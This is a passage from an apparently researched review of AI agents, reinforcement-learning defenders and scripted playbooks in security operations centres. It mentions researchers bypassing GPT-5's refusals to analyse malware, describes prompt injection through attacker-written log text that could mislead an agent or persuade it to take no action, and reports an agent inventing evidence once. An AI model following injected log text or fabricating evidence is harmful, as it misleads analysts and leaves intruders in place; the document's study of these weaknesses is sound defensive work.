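Models have improved quickly, so these scores are already out of date for the best agents. But the gap between the two columns matters for response. An investigation had about nine questions, and an early mistake often spoiled later answers. For instance, an agent that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not analyse it. If an agent answers eight questions correctly but misses a second infected machine, a response based on its answers will leave the intruder inside.

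The best models also did better on some parts of an attack than on others. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 answered at least 90% of questions about scanning correctly, but only 71% and 67%, respectively, of those about how the intruder first got in, which responders need to know to block that route. GPT-5 also returned policy-violation errors on some tasks until the researchers bypassed its restrictions, so a SOC should check before an emergency whether its agent will refuse to examine malware.

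Solutions to the exercises are available online, so the models could have memorised some of them. To check, Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 four exercises published after its training data ended. It answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, close to its score on the main test. Twenty questions are too few for a precise comparison, but memorisation does not seem to explain most of the main test score.

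The models did much better at triage. The researchers gave four of them 135 network alerts, 55 real and 80 false, each with a recording of the relevant traffic. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the attacks and all 80 false alarms, while Claude-4.5-Sonnet recognised 54 attacks and 73 false alarms. Because the test included only 55 attacks, GPT-5's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. A SOC needs a much narrower range to decide whether an agent may close alerts.

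Triage is also easier when someone has already selected the evidence. Tsegai and colleagues give their agents an alert and let them search a working SIEM, so an agent can fail by never looking in the right place. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives an agent no alert or other hints. The agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and has to find the times of the malicious events.

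*SecRespond* (2026) is closer to the work that follows a real break-in. It tested 23 leading models on 10 compromised cloud servers. Each agent received a copy of the server's disk, along with alerts and security scans. It had to report every intrusion and weakness and write a plan to fix them. No model achieved complete detection and remediation on any server. The agents reliably found problems that an alert had exposed, but struggled to search the disk for intrusions that had triggered no alert. Their plans were often incomplete.

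Complete success is a strict standard, and an agent that finds most of an intrusion can still save responders a lot of time. The kind of errors an agent makes matters more than its failure rate. An agent that struggles to find what the alerts missed could reasonably propose isolating a server that an alert has flagged, but it would be a poor judge of whether that server is clean enough to reconnect.

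### Planning a recovery

General-purpose models sometimes recommend steps that sound sensible but do nothing to end an incident. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a method meant to filter out such steps. It uses six yes-or-no values to track whether responders have contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. Recovery is complete when all six are "yes".

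The method starts with a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters, trained further on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. When an incident arrives, software looks up current information about any addresses or vulnerabilities in the logs. The model then proposes three possible next actions and predicts how the rest of the recovery would go after each one. The program chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery, and repeats this process until the model predicts that all six values are "yes".

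Hammar and colleagues compared the method with larger models on records of 25 attacks from four public datasets, plus five false alarms. They measured recovery time in actions, not minutes, and counted an action with unnecessary steps as two.

| Method | Average recovery time | Recoveries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 4.5% |
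| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 4.2% |
| Method without the predictions | 20.9 | 7.8% |
| Method without the extra training | 25.7 | 12.6% |

The small model alone did worse than the large ones, so the gain came from the extra training and from comparing predicted outcomes. Newer models have since superseded the larger ones. A follow-up paper, *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), reports recovery up to 23% faster than with the models used for comparison.

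Hammar and colleagues also prove a limit on useless actions, which they call hallucinated. Let h be the probability that a proposed action is useless. If the program always picks a useful action when at least one is available, it fails only when all N candidates are useless, with probability hᴺ. To estimate h, researchers can check L sample actions by hand. If a share ĥ of them is useless, then

P(h ≥ ĥ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L).

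The researchers used 30 samples, which gives an ε of 0.28 at 99% confidence. If, hypothetically, 10% of the samples were useless, the true rate could be as high as 38%. With three candidates, the chance that all are useless would then be at most 0.38³, or about 5%.

This depends on the program's ability to tell useful actions from useless ones, and the proof sets a very demanding condition for that. Let δ be the smallest reduction in expected recovery time from a useful action, η the total error in the model's predicted probabilities of what happens next, and J and J̃ the longest true and predicted recovery times. The proof requires

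δ > 2ηJ(J̃ + 1).

If a useful action saves at least one step and both recovery times are 13, η must be less than 1/364, which means the model's predictions must be off by less than 0.3 percentage points in total. The tests suggest that the condition did not fully hold, because useless actions became rarer with more candidates, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Results on hard incidents can also be worse than the average, since if the model gets one completely wrong, all three candidates may be useless.

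More importantly for a SOC, the definition of a hallucinated action covers only actions that make no progress. Isolating the order database may contain an attack quickly and still do far more harm than it prevents, but recovery time does not measure that harm. The method could therefore select a disruptive plan because it is short. Hammar and colleagues recommend that a person validate the method's actions before execution in most cases, and they suggest adding other performance measures in future work.

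### Learning from simulated attacks

A reinforcement-learning responder learns from simulated attacks and needs no examples of good responses. Researchers have tested more than 35 methods on CAGE-2, a simulation from a public competition. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the CAGE-2 network as 13 machines in three zones. The attacker starts on an employee's machine and must pass through the office servers to reach the operational zone.

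Four concepts define the problem.

- The **state** is everything that is true of the network, including which machines the attacker controls. CAGE-2 has more than 10⁴⁷ possible states, according to *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025). The defender sees only a summary, four bits of information for each machine.
- An **action** is one of 145 choices, such as analysing a machine, removing a malicious program, restoring the machine or setting up a decoy.
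- The **reward** is a number after each step. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the defender loses points according to how much access the attacker has, and loses more each time it restores a machine. A perfect score is zero.
- The **policy** turns what the defender sees into an action, usually with a neural network.

Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

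where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ makes later losses count for less. At 0.99, a point lost 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point today. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) gives a typical example, with 500,000 steps of training in games of 200 steps, or 2,500 simulated attacks. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that makes successful actions more likely but limits how far the policy can change at once.

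The reward plays the same role as B and C in the threshold rule. Suppose the defender would lose four more points before the game ends if an infected machine were left alone, and restoring a machine deducts one point whether or not it is infected. Restoring is worthwhile if the probability of infection is above 25%. Training should lead to a policy with a threshold close to that, even though nobody writes it in. If the penalty for restoring is unrealistic, the policy will learn the wrong threshold.

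Hammar and colleagues compared their language-model method with PPO on CAGE-2 and one other simulated intrusion. Recovery times and failure rates were similar, and on CAGE-2 the language model took fewer ineffective actions. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, while the language model needed none. However, the researchers left out decoys, measured recovery time instead of the competition's score, and used a standard PPO policy as the baseline. The comparison therefore does not establish that a language model can match the strongest policies built for CAGE-2.

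For PPO, the simulator is a bigger obstacle than the training time. PPO can learn only from a program that imitates the network and the attacker, and few organisations have a good one. A language model can start from logs, but it takes longer to choose each action because it has to generate and compare several possible recoveries, whereas a trained policy chooses an action almost immediately.

A language model can also help train a policy. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), the model suggests suitable actions for particular machines during training, and the policy receives extra reward when it chooses one of them.

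### What the scores measure

In CAGE-4, a later simulation, a team of agents defends a larger network with simulated employees. The team loses points when employees lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two learned defenders that researchers usually compare new ones with, and reproduced their published scores of about −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert.

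They also found that the simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty the competition's reward tables do not list. If the agent receiving the order is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts the point. These penalties account for 41% of the points KEEP loses, and for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders in a direct comparison. H-MARL's lead therefore comes mostly from ordering fewer restorations. That is an advantage if KEEP's extra restorations were unnecessary, but it is different from being better at keeping attackers out.

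The audit includes a comparison with a hand-written rule, which is rare in this field. By KEEP's own criterion, 46% of its restorations were correct. When the researchers let the rule intervene, 65% were correct and the defenders recovered more machines. This version scored 333 points worse than KEEP when it sent orders to busy agents, almost entirely because of the scoring penalty, but there was no clear difference in score when it waited until the agents were free. Judged by the first score alone, the rule would wrongly appear to defend very badly.

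Luck also affects the scores. Two runs of the same policy against the same 100 simulated attacks can differ by as much as 15 points, while fewer than 5 points separated the top two entries in the competition. The choice of attacker has a far larger effect. When Rice and colleagues made the simulated attacker concentrate on causing damage, both defenders lost about six times as many points.

### From the simulator to a real network

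A policy can learn the habits of the attackers it trained against. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested a successful CAGE-2 defender from Cardiff that chooses between expert policies for two attackers. Against a slower version of one attacker, it chose the policy for the other and did very badly. Real intruders often change their pace, and one who pauses overnight may behave unlike any attacker in the training data.

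A policy can also adapt to faults in the simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) found bugs in CAGE-2, including one that misidentified a decoy for one service as a decoy for another. These bugs probably influenced the strategies that defenders learned.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulator and reality into two parts. The simulated network may behave differently from the real one, and the researchers may have set the wrong task even if the network is accurate. Ordinary users matter to both. If a simulation has no employees whose work the defender can interrupt, the policy trains with a C of zero in the threshold rule and may learn to stop attacks by cutting off normal traffic.

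A policy trained in a simulator also has to be connected to real tools. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained a policy in a simulator and tested it on a cyber range, a practice network of working machines. A translation program converted events on the range into the format used in training, and the policy's choices into commands. An error in either direction could make a good policy act on the wrong machine, so this program needs as much testing as the policy.

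*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites success rates as low as 66% when policies move from a simulator to emulation, which runs real software on a test network. A production network, with real employees and attackers, would be harder still. FOE-Dreamer reduces the gap between simulator and emulation by collecting data from the test network and using it to train a model of the network's behaviour. Most of the policy's training happens inside that model, because running thousands of attacks on working machines would take too long.

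Playbooks already isolate and rebuild machines in production without a person's approval, but Rice and colleagues know of no production system whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Simulations help show how rewards and attackers shape a policy, but they do not yet justify giving a learned policy control of a company's servers.

### Text written by attackers

Unlike a trained policy with 52 bits of input, a language-model agent may mistake text that attackers wrote in logs and emails for instructions. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure to separate commands from the material they apply to "instruction boundary collapse".

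Security logs routinely record attackers' input. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested whether this text could mislead gpt-4o-mini when the model classified logs, summarised them or recommended remedies, using 200 logs for each condition and several levels of protection. The model is small and was the weakest of the four that Jajodia and colleagues tested on triage, so its error rates would be a poor guide to those of a stronger agent. But agents are vulnerable to such text because of the way they receive evidence, so a SOC needs to test every new model for this weakness.

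A playbook that compares an address with a list cannot treat the address as an instruction, though attackers can still use an address that is not on the list. A verifier like the one in SOCpilot is similarly protected because it checks the names of the proposed actions and does not follow text in the logs. It would stop a misled agent from restoring a server without approval, as long as the attacker cannot write to the system that holds the approval records.

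Checking the agent's plan against rules would help much less if the attacker persuaded the agent to do nothing. A plan with no actions breaks no approval or ordering rule. Only a rule that makes an action mandatory could catch the omission, and SOCpilot's main test had only one such rule, which covered a single pattern of commands. A SOC that lets an agent close alerts could add rules for the cases that are most dangerous to miss. For example, a script could send every alert about a domain controller to an analyst, whatever the agent's verdict.

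## Scripted playbooks in operation

SOCs have run playbooks for years, but few researchers have studied them in operation. The best-documented trial covers one of the least dangerous response actions, which is blocking addresses, domains and files that others have linked to an attack.

### Blocking indicators for state governments

Many SOCs subscribe to lists of such indicators and never use them. Watson (2021), in *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense*, blames the lists' length, errors and lack of context, and adds that analysts are already busy with alerts from their own networks. The Johns Hopkins laboratory tried to solve this with playbooks in a one-year CISA-funded pilot. The pilot used the live systems of Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas, Maricopa County in Arizona, and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which passes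 threat information between US state and local governments.

Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, explains how a sharing centre can filter indicators before they reach a SOC. Software picks out indicators that turned up in a suspicious context, drops search engines and other services that members need, and runs quick tests on the rest. A newly registered domain scores well, for example, because few organisations can depend on it yet. The centre does not wait for proof that the domain is hostile, because attackers often abandon a domain before anyone can prove it.

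In the companion paper on responding to indicators, Frick describes what a playbook at the receiving organisation does when the centre sends out a domain, such as the invented parcel-help.example.

1. The script applies local rules about what hostile indicators look like, and discards the domain if it seems to be a false positive.
2. It checks whether the firewall or another security tool already blocks the domain. If so, there is nothing left to do.
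3. It compares the domain with an allow list of resources that operations use. A match goes to an analyst.
4. It searches the organisation's records for any person or tool that has ever contacted the domain. If it finds none, it blocks the domain.
5. If somebody has contacted the domain, the script consults more logs, reputation services and the organisation's policies. It then either blocks the domain or sends it to an analyst.

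The playbook searches the organisation's own records before looking up reputations, partly because lookups use bandwidth and paid licences. This order can delay action when the organisation most needs it. If an employee opened the parcel page yesterday and typed in a password, the domain fails the fourth test and waits for more checks. A SOC that copies the playbook should therefore also raise an alert whenever the search finds contact with the domain.

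Frick recommends a modular design that lets staff easily undo a block if operations later need the domain. The playbook also records its blocks so that analysts can review them regularly in bulk instead of approving each one beforehand. According to Frick, this used analysts' time more efficiently in the pilots, but the paper gives no figures.

### What the pilot's numbers mean

The paper reports that "up to 99%" of indicators, excluding false positives, met the threshold for automatic blocking. This is a maximum, not an average. If a feed delivers 1,000 indicators and the first filter discards 400, then at the maximum rate the organisation has never contacted 594 of the remaining 600. Software can block those, which leaves six for further checks.

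A random list of small foreign websites would also do very well on this test, because most organisations have never contacted most of the internet. The result therefore doesn't show that 99% of the blocks were correct. Because organisations contact so little of the internet, many of the blocks probably never stop anything. They help only if an attacker later uses the same address or domain against the organisation.

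Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that one state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source first appeared, and half a million over several days. The laboratory does not define "attack", and a single machine scanning a network can make thousands of connection attempts, so we can't tell from these figures how many intrusions were prevented.

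The timing results are easier to interpret. WorkScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes* gives three figures for the time between detecting an indicator and blocking it.

| Process | Time to block |
|---|---|
| Staff do everything by hand | Up to about three days |
| Software does the work, but a person approves it | About eight hours |
| Software does everything | About three minutes |

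CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* gives the three days as an average. All these figures come from organisations that built, ran or paid for the pilot, and none of those organisations describes a control group. But the gap is so large that even serious exaggeration would not change the conclusion. Since the automated steps take minutes, waiting for approval probably accounts for nearly all of the eight hours. An earlier pilot at three financial institutions had a similar but smaller problem. IACD (2018), the laboratory's automation programme, found that a compulsory manual review before closing each case added about three hours on average.

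Those hours matter because indicators lose their value over time. Watson explains that attackers routinely change the servers they use to control infected machines, and that security vendors add known indicators to their own products. A SOC's block is useful mainly between the first sighting and the vendors' update. A block added after three days of manual work may only duplicate what the antivirus software already does.

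The pilot's main gap is data on mistaken blocks, which the threshold calculation also requires. Neither Frick nor CISA reports how many blocks staff had to reverse or how long the mistakes lasted. Automatic blocking is therefore supported by solid reasoning about low regret and good evidence of speed, but not by a published error rate.

### When people write and follow playbooks

Somebody has to write down a response before software can run it, and writers leave a lot out. In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) asked 12 professionals at two organisations to each write one playbook for password guessing and one for the misuse of a valid password, both mainly for people to follow. Each professional used a flowchart method from the Johns Hopkins programme for one playbook and a text-based method from NIST for the other. The flowchart playbooks took 33 minutes to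 write on average, and the text-based ones took 42.

Three senior security managers judged 11 of the 24 playbooks not detailed enough for real use. Seven omitted steps that an expert would take for granted. One, for instance, treated a login to a decoy account as an attack without first checking whether an administrator had logged in to keep the account from expiring. Four relied too much on automation. Several playbooks automatically disabled accounts during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators responding to it.

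One of the organisations then adopted two of the highest-rated playbooks. Purchasing and approvals took three weeks, after which an engineer built a dashboard for the new alerts in an hour. An insider working with the researchers staged three attacks without warning, and five employees took part in the exercises.

| Exercise | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | Two people noticed after 10 and 12 minutes, and each found the source within an hour | One person missed the alert at least 19 times and noticed after 14 days |
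| Misused password | One person resolved it in 65 minutes | The same junior had not noticed after 11 days |
| Misused password, with revised playbooks | None took part | Two people noticed after 3 and 5 minutes, and responded in 90 and 104 minutes |

Before the third exercise, staff added exact commands, click-by-click instructions, a table of contents and notes on whom to inform. Managers also encouraged juniors to ask senior colleagues for help. The improvement was large, but with so few people and so many changes at once, it's impossible to tell which change caused it. One of the two juniors had also taken part in both earlier exercises. Stevens and colleagues counted any response under 140 minutes as a success, based on an older CrowdStrike estimate of how fast intruders spread. Every response in the table took longer than the 29-minute average for 2025.

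The two experienced staff members succeeded in the first two exercises largely without the playbooks. One said that looking at the playbook "just slowed me down", and both filled in missing details from memory. Software running a playbook would not overlook the same alert 19 times, but it cannot supply a step that the writer forgot. A SOC that automates a playbook its senior analysts like may therefore find that the playbook omits difficult steps the analysts had been supplying themselves.

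### What organisations put in their playbooks

In *Do You Play It by the Books?*, Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024) examined 1,221 published playbooks from 14 sources, many of them SOAR vendors, then surveyed 147 practitioners and interviewed nine. The full study also appears in Schlette's doctoral dissertation, *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023). The playbooks had a median of 10 steps, and 97% of all steps were automated. The researchers sorted nearly 17,000 steps by purpose.

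| Purpose | Share of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control the sequence | 31% | Choose a branch or call another playbook |
| Investigate | 27% | Look up a file's reputation |
| Handle data | 22% | Extract an address from a report |
| Manage tickets and messages | 14% | Open a case or notify a colleague |
| Act against the threat | 6% | Block an address or quarantine a machine |

These scripts mostly do clerical work and research. The proportions are shares of steps and don't measure risk. They also describe templates distributed by vendors and others, which may differ from what a SOC runs.

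Playbooks usually differ between organisations. About 40% of the survey's respondents used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of those respondents had modified them. One interviewee complained that such playbooks are "either too generic or too specific for certain products". The organisations' own malware playbooks averaged 10 steps, with a standard deviation of 8, so some teams had a handful of steps and others well over a dozen for the same kind of incident.

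When asked what shapes their response procedures, 79% of respondents named technology, 69% internal directives, 66% people and 52% laws and regulations. At one company described in the interviews, only staff in the United States may handle incidents that affect US military contracts, so the playbook has to reassign those cases. Another company assesses each incident under European privacy law and informs the authorities. Others depend on cloud providers or outside contractors to carry out a response, and can only ask them to act.

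The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks, and most interviewees worked for large companies with headquarters in Germany, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Organizations outside this sample almost certainly need to make local changes too. CISA published 85 free workflows after the state pilot and warned that users would have to adapt them to their own technology and policies.

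### How playbooks break

Some incidents do not match any branch that the playbook's writer foresaw. The managers who reviewed the playbooks for Stevens and colleagues found many of them too linear, with no provision for tasks that could run in parallel. Some of the writers wanted more branches for different outcomes. For example, a script might reset a stolen password and close the case when the intruder has already created a second account. Every step would succeed, but the intruder would still have access. A script is safer if it closes a case only when specific conditions hold and sends every other case to a person, as the indicator playbook does with domains it cannot classify.

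Other failures start in the products that a playbook controls. IACD's *Shareable Automation and Orchestration Workflows* (2020) reports that the state pilot's workflows depended on each partner's particular technology and could need heavy modification if a partner changed its tools. Even if a reputation service only renames the field "score", a script that reads a missing score as zero will treat every malicious file as harmless. Similarly, in the Oak Ridge test, one SOAR tool lost its internet connection and returned a wrong result without stopping. A script should treat a missing answer as unknown and alert a person. A daily test on one harmless file and one known malicious file would also catch the renamed field.

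It is harder to notice when a list goes out of date. The indicator playbook relies on the assumption that nobody needs a domain that nobody has contacted, but whether that holds depends on how far back the records go. If a SOC keeps 90 days of logs, a tax website that payroll uses only in January looks unused in October. A new supplier's website looks unused until the day the contract starts. Frick's undo module limits the damage once somebody notices a mistaken block. Watson suggests letting old blocks lapse, because vendors' products should have taken over the blocking by then.

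Playbooks create work for engineers. In *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation*, Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews and discussions with security specialists and concluded that writing machine-readable playbooks by hand takes a lot of time. They also found that it is hard to keep the executable version consistent with the higher-level procedure that people read. If the two differ, an analyst may expect the software to ask before it disables an account when it no longer does.

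In SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), 68% of respondents named the engineering needed to deploy and maintain automation as one of SOAR's most challenging attributes, ahead of software costs at 48%. About 59% of organisations had more than 10 security tools in their SOC. As a rough illustration, if each of 10 tools changes twice a year and each change affects five playbooks, the team has 100 playbook checks a year. At half a day each, these checks would take almost a quarter of one engineer's time, not counting work on new playbooks.

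Organisations tend to put off testing playbooks when other work is more urgent. A year after the exercises, the organisation that Stevens and colleagues studied had written seven more playbooks and used them in monthly training, but had not run another unannounced exercise.

### Is SOAR obsolete?

Several vendors now say that SOAR is outdated. SecuritySenses, a site that collects vendors' posts, carries one headlined "SOAR is Dead" and another claiming that AI-driven SOC platforms have left SOAR behind. "SOAR is Dead" concedes that SOAR "mostly delivered" for a while.

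Surveys of practitioners suggest that many SOCs came to scripted automation late and are still extending it. In Filkins (2019), *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey*, 59% of respondents said their organisations had little or no automation of key security and response tasks. By 2024, according to SANS Institute, 52% had automated their response to phishing, 43% vulnerability management and 42% the gathering of extra data about alerts. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not measure growth.

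*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) lists SOAR among the technologies that SOCs have already absorbed. Security executives in the survey ranked a lack of automation and orchestration among the biggest barriers to using their SOC fully, just behind poor visibility of the organisation's systems. Of the 444 respondents to the main survey, 79% used AI, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. Teams that have not done so are unlikely to have replaced their playbooks with AI. SANS surveys have commercial sponsors and do not sample SOCs at random, but they are better evidence than advertisements for products meant to replace playbooks.

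The vendors have a point about the cost. SANS Institute concluded in 2024 that SOAR had not delivered on its promise to make automation available to whole SOC teams. An agent might cope with the renamed field or notice the intruder's second account, but it would still need working connections to the same tools, an up-to-date list of critical machines and rules about what it may do. In *2025 State of AI-Driven Security Automation* (2025), a survey by the automation vendor BlinkOps, 44% of security leaders said they needed more engineers to build and maintain workflows, even though nearly all respondents planned to adopt agents.

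Reliable figures on automatic containment are much harder to find. Swimlane, which sells automation, puts the adoption of "automated incident response" at 39% in *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, but that phrase could cover anything from opening a ticket to isolating a server. The 2024 SANS survey found that organisations had succeeded mostly with mature, well-understood processes such as phishing, while responding to breaches remained a priority for the future. That finding and the small share of countermeasures in published playbooks suggest that far fewer SOCs automate containment than email triage.

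BlinkOps reports that 43% of organisations plan to have agents isolate users or devices automatically when their behaviour looks abnormal, and that 52% still expect human oversight in high-risk cases. Plans are a poor guide to practice here. In three consecutive surveys, Crowley found that more SOCs planned to move to a cloud-based design within a year than had moved in the previous year.

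## AI agents in operation

The surveys record what SOCs plan to do with agents. The most detailed account of an agent in use comes from a university SOC where two researchers took jobs as analysts. Their agent could look up information but not change anything. Vendors run the systems that isolate machines and disable accounts without human approval, and they have published much less about how often those systems are wrong.

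### An agent with read-only tools

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, where most analysts are students working 10 to 20 hours a week. Two doctoral students trained as tier 1 analysts, worked regular shifts and recorded which tasks took up time. Much of the time was spent copying values between browser tabs. For an alert about a suspicious external address, the analyst checked reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it, used a lookup tool to find the device, and then looked up the device's owner in a portal.

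The researchers built a ReAct agent that makes these lookups and drafts the closing report. It runs on a computer inside the SOC, mostly with the 30-billion-parameter model GLM-4.7-Flash, so names and internal addresses stay on the university's network. The agent can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so it cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change any other system.

A failed run therefore directly wastes only one investigation, however important the server in the alert. In the threshold rule, C falls to the few minutes an analyst spends reading. The indirect harm can be much greater, because an analyst who believes a wrong draft may close the alert for a real attack.

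The SOC made the agent optional for experienced analysts during the last four months of the fieldwork. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six of them ran 108 tickets through it, though three accounted for 100 of those. The researchers then compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 98 | 91% |
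| The recommended action, or the advice to do nothing | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

Analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, because the model could have made up what it wrote about a flagged address. The researchers then changed the software to capture a screenshot of each service's page and attach it to the draft. The model handled only text, so it could not have forged an image. Analysts ran the other 105 tickets through the agent after this change, and by the last four weeks of measurement they were using it on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

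The researchers estimated time savings of 30–50% for the three heaviest users. That estimate is based mostly on interviews with the analysts, and the recorded times only partly support it.

| Analyst | Median minutes per ticket with the agent | Analyst's own estimate for manual work |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 | 10–20 |
| A3 | 7.6 | About 15, and up to 60 for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 | 8 for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one |

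Nobody timed the manual work itself. The recorded times include breaks and time analysts spent on other alerts, so the middle column overstates the effort. A3 probably saved a lot of time. A5 either brought harder tickets to the agent or saved very little.

### Reuse and accuracy

Analysts reused the agent's drafts on 91% of tickets, which means they found those drafts good enough to sign. It doesn't establish that the drafts were correct. The analysts had read the agent's reasoning before settling on a verdict, and nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently. Analysts also chose which tickets to bring to the agent, and may have picked the ones they expected it to handle well.

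The most dangerous error would be labelling a real attack harmless. The agent labelled 38 tickets harmless, and the published counts imply that analysts agreed every time. Their agreement is weak evidence that the agent was right, because analysts in the trial of Microsoft's phishing agent accepted 46% of false clearances. Even if the analysts who reviewed the 38 tickets would have caught every mistake, finding none is consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%.

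When analysts did overrule the agent, they nearly always made its verdict milder. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students routinely set up such tunnels, but the agent could not learn this from any of its tools. Someone could add this fact to the agent's instructions or write a filter rule, but either change might also clear an intruder's tunnel.

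Among the seven tickets that the agent called malicious and the analyst called harmless, the researchers found one clear error by the agent. A computer had contacted a legitimate service that reports a visitor's internet address. Some malware uses the same service, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The agent wrote its report as though the sample were on the computer, and looked up the sample's reputation. Screenshots protect analysts against invented results, but not against misreadings of real ones. A screenshot of this lookup would have shown a genuine result that was irrelevant to the case.

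The other six disagreements were matters of judgement. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, which the analysts took as a reason to close the ticket.

The agent also invented evidence once, listing a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Two failed tool calls were much easier to spot because they produced errors.

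Analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 of the 70 tickets that the agent had not judged harmless. In two of those cases, somebody had already taken the action. Some of the other recommendations may have been mild, but if the agent had acted on its own advice, it would have done something its users thought unnecessary on almost half of the 70 tickets. This is a good reason to start an agent with read-only tools, since a SOC can count the rejected recommendations before any of them affects a system.

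Analysts may not stay vigilant, however. Near the end of the study, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). The students in the life-support simulator also checked less carefully when they had never seen their aid fail. The Companion researchers add that the university had not officially approved the agent, so analysts used it at their own risk and may have been more careful than with a sanctioned product.

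### What analysts ask a language model

Analysts who have a language model but no agent to draft the report seldom ask the model for a verdict. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts were volunteers who used the model through a browser page for whatever work they chose.

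| Purpose | Share of queries | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Understand or write a command | 31% | "What does [this command] do?" |
| Write or edit text | 22% | "Make this better" |
| Understand or write code and search patterns | 11% | "What does this script do?" |

Analysts asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of all queries. They did so in 3% of the 950 queries about commands, and those requests came from seven people. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and explanations but prefer to make the decision themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show log excerpts by default and leave out the verdict.

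The analysts' behaviour fits that reading, but the set-up also discouraged them from asking for a verdict. GPT-4 had no connection to the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. A model without access to the evidence cannot judge a case well. The university's agent had that access and gave a verdict on every ticket without being asked, and its users kept two thirds of those verdicts.

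An analyst can also receive a judgement without asking for one. Singh and colleagues found that when GPT-4 answered questions about commands, it often inferred their purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who asks what a command does and reads that it "is trying to login" without a password has already received much of that judgement.

Analysts' use of GPT-4 grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model lightly. One of the light users stopped after two wrong answers in a row, but others carried on after apparent errors. The study did not measure whether GPT-4 made anyone faster or more accurate. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that supported the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data that will compare analysts' experiences with the logs.

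### Systems that contain attacks without asking

Most SOCs that use AI do not let it act automatically. *Agentic SOC explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Among teams with AI in the SOC, 57% required a person to review every verdict, and only 30% let the AI carry out even low-risk actions automatically.

Three companies describe products that go further. Microsoft builds "automatic attack disruption" into its Defender security software. Sophos (2026) runs a SOC for 40,000 customers. Blackpoint Cyber (2026) sells an agent that protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, mainly through the contractors that manage smaller companies' computers.

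| | Microsoft | Sophos | Blackpoint Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions without approval | Contain or isolate a device, block its address, contain or disable an account | Whatever resolves the cases that AI is authorised to handle, with no list of actions | Suspend an account, force a password reset, end active sessions |
| Confidence required | "99% or higher" | No figure | A threshold, with no published value |
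| Exceptions | Accounts, device groups and addresses that the customer excludes | High-stakes or unfamiliar cases, which go to an analyst | Cases below the threshold, which go to an analyst |
| Undo | Staff release the device or enable the account | A matching reversal for most supported actions | No published procedure |
| Final choice | Trained models and detectors, with no account of how they combine | Not stated | A trained model's output, checked against a threshold |

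### Microsoft's attack disruption

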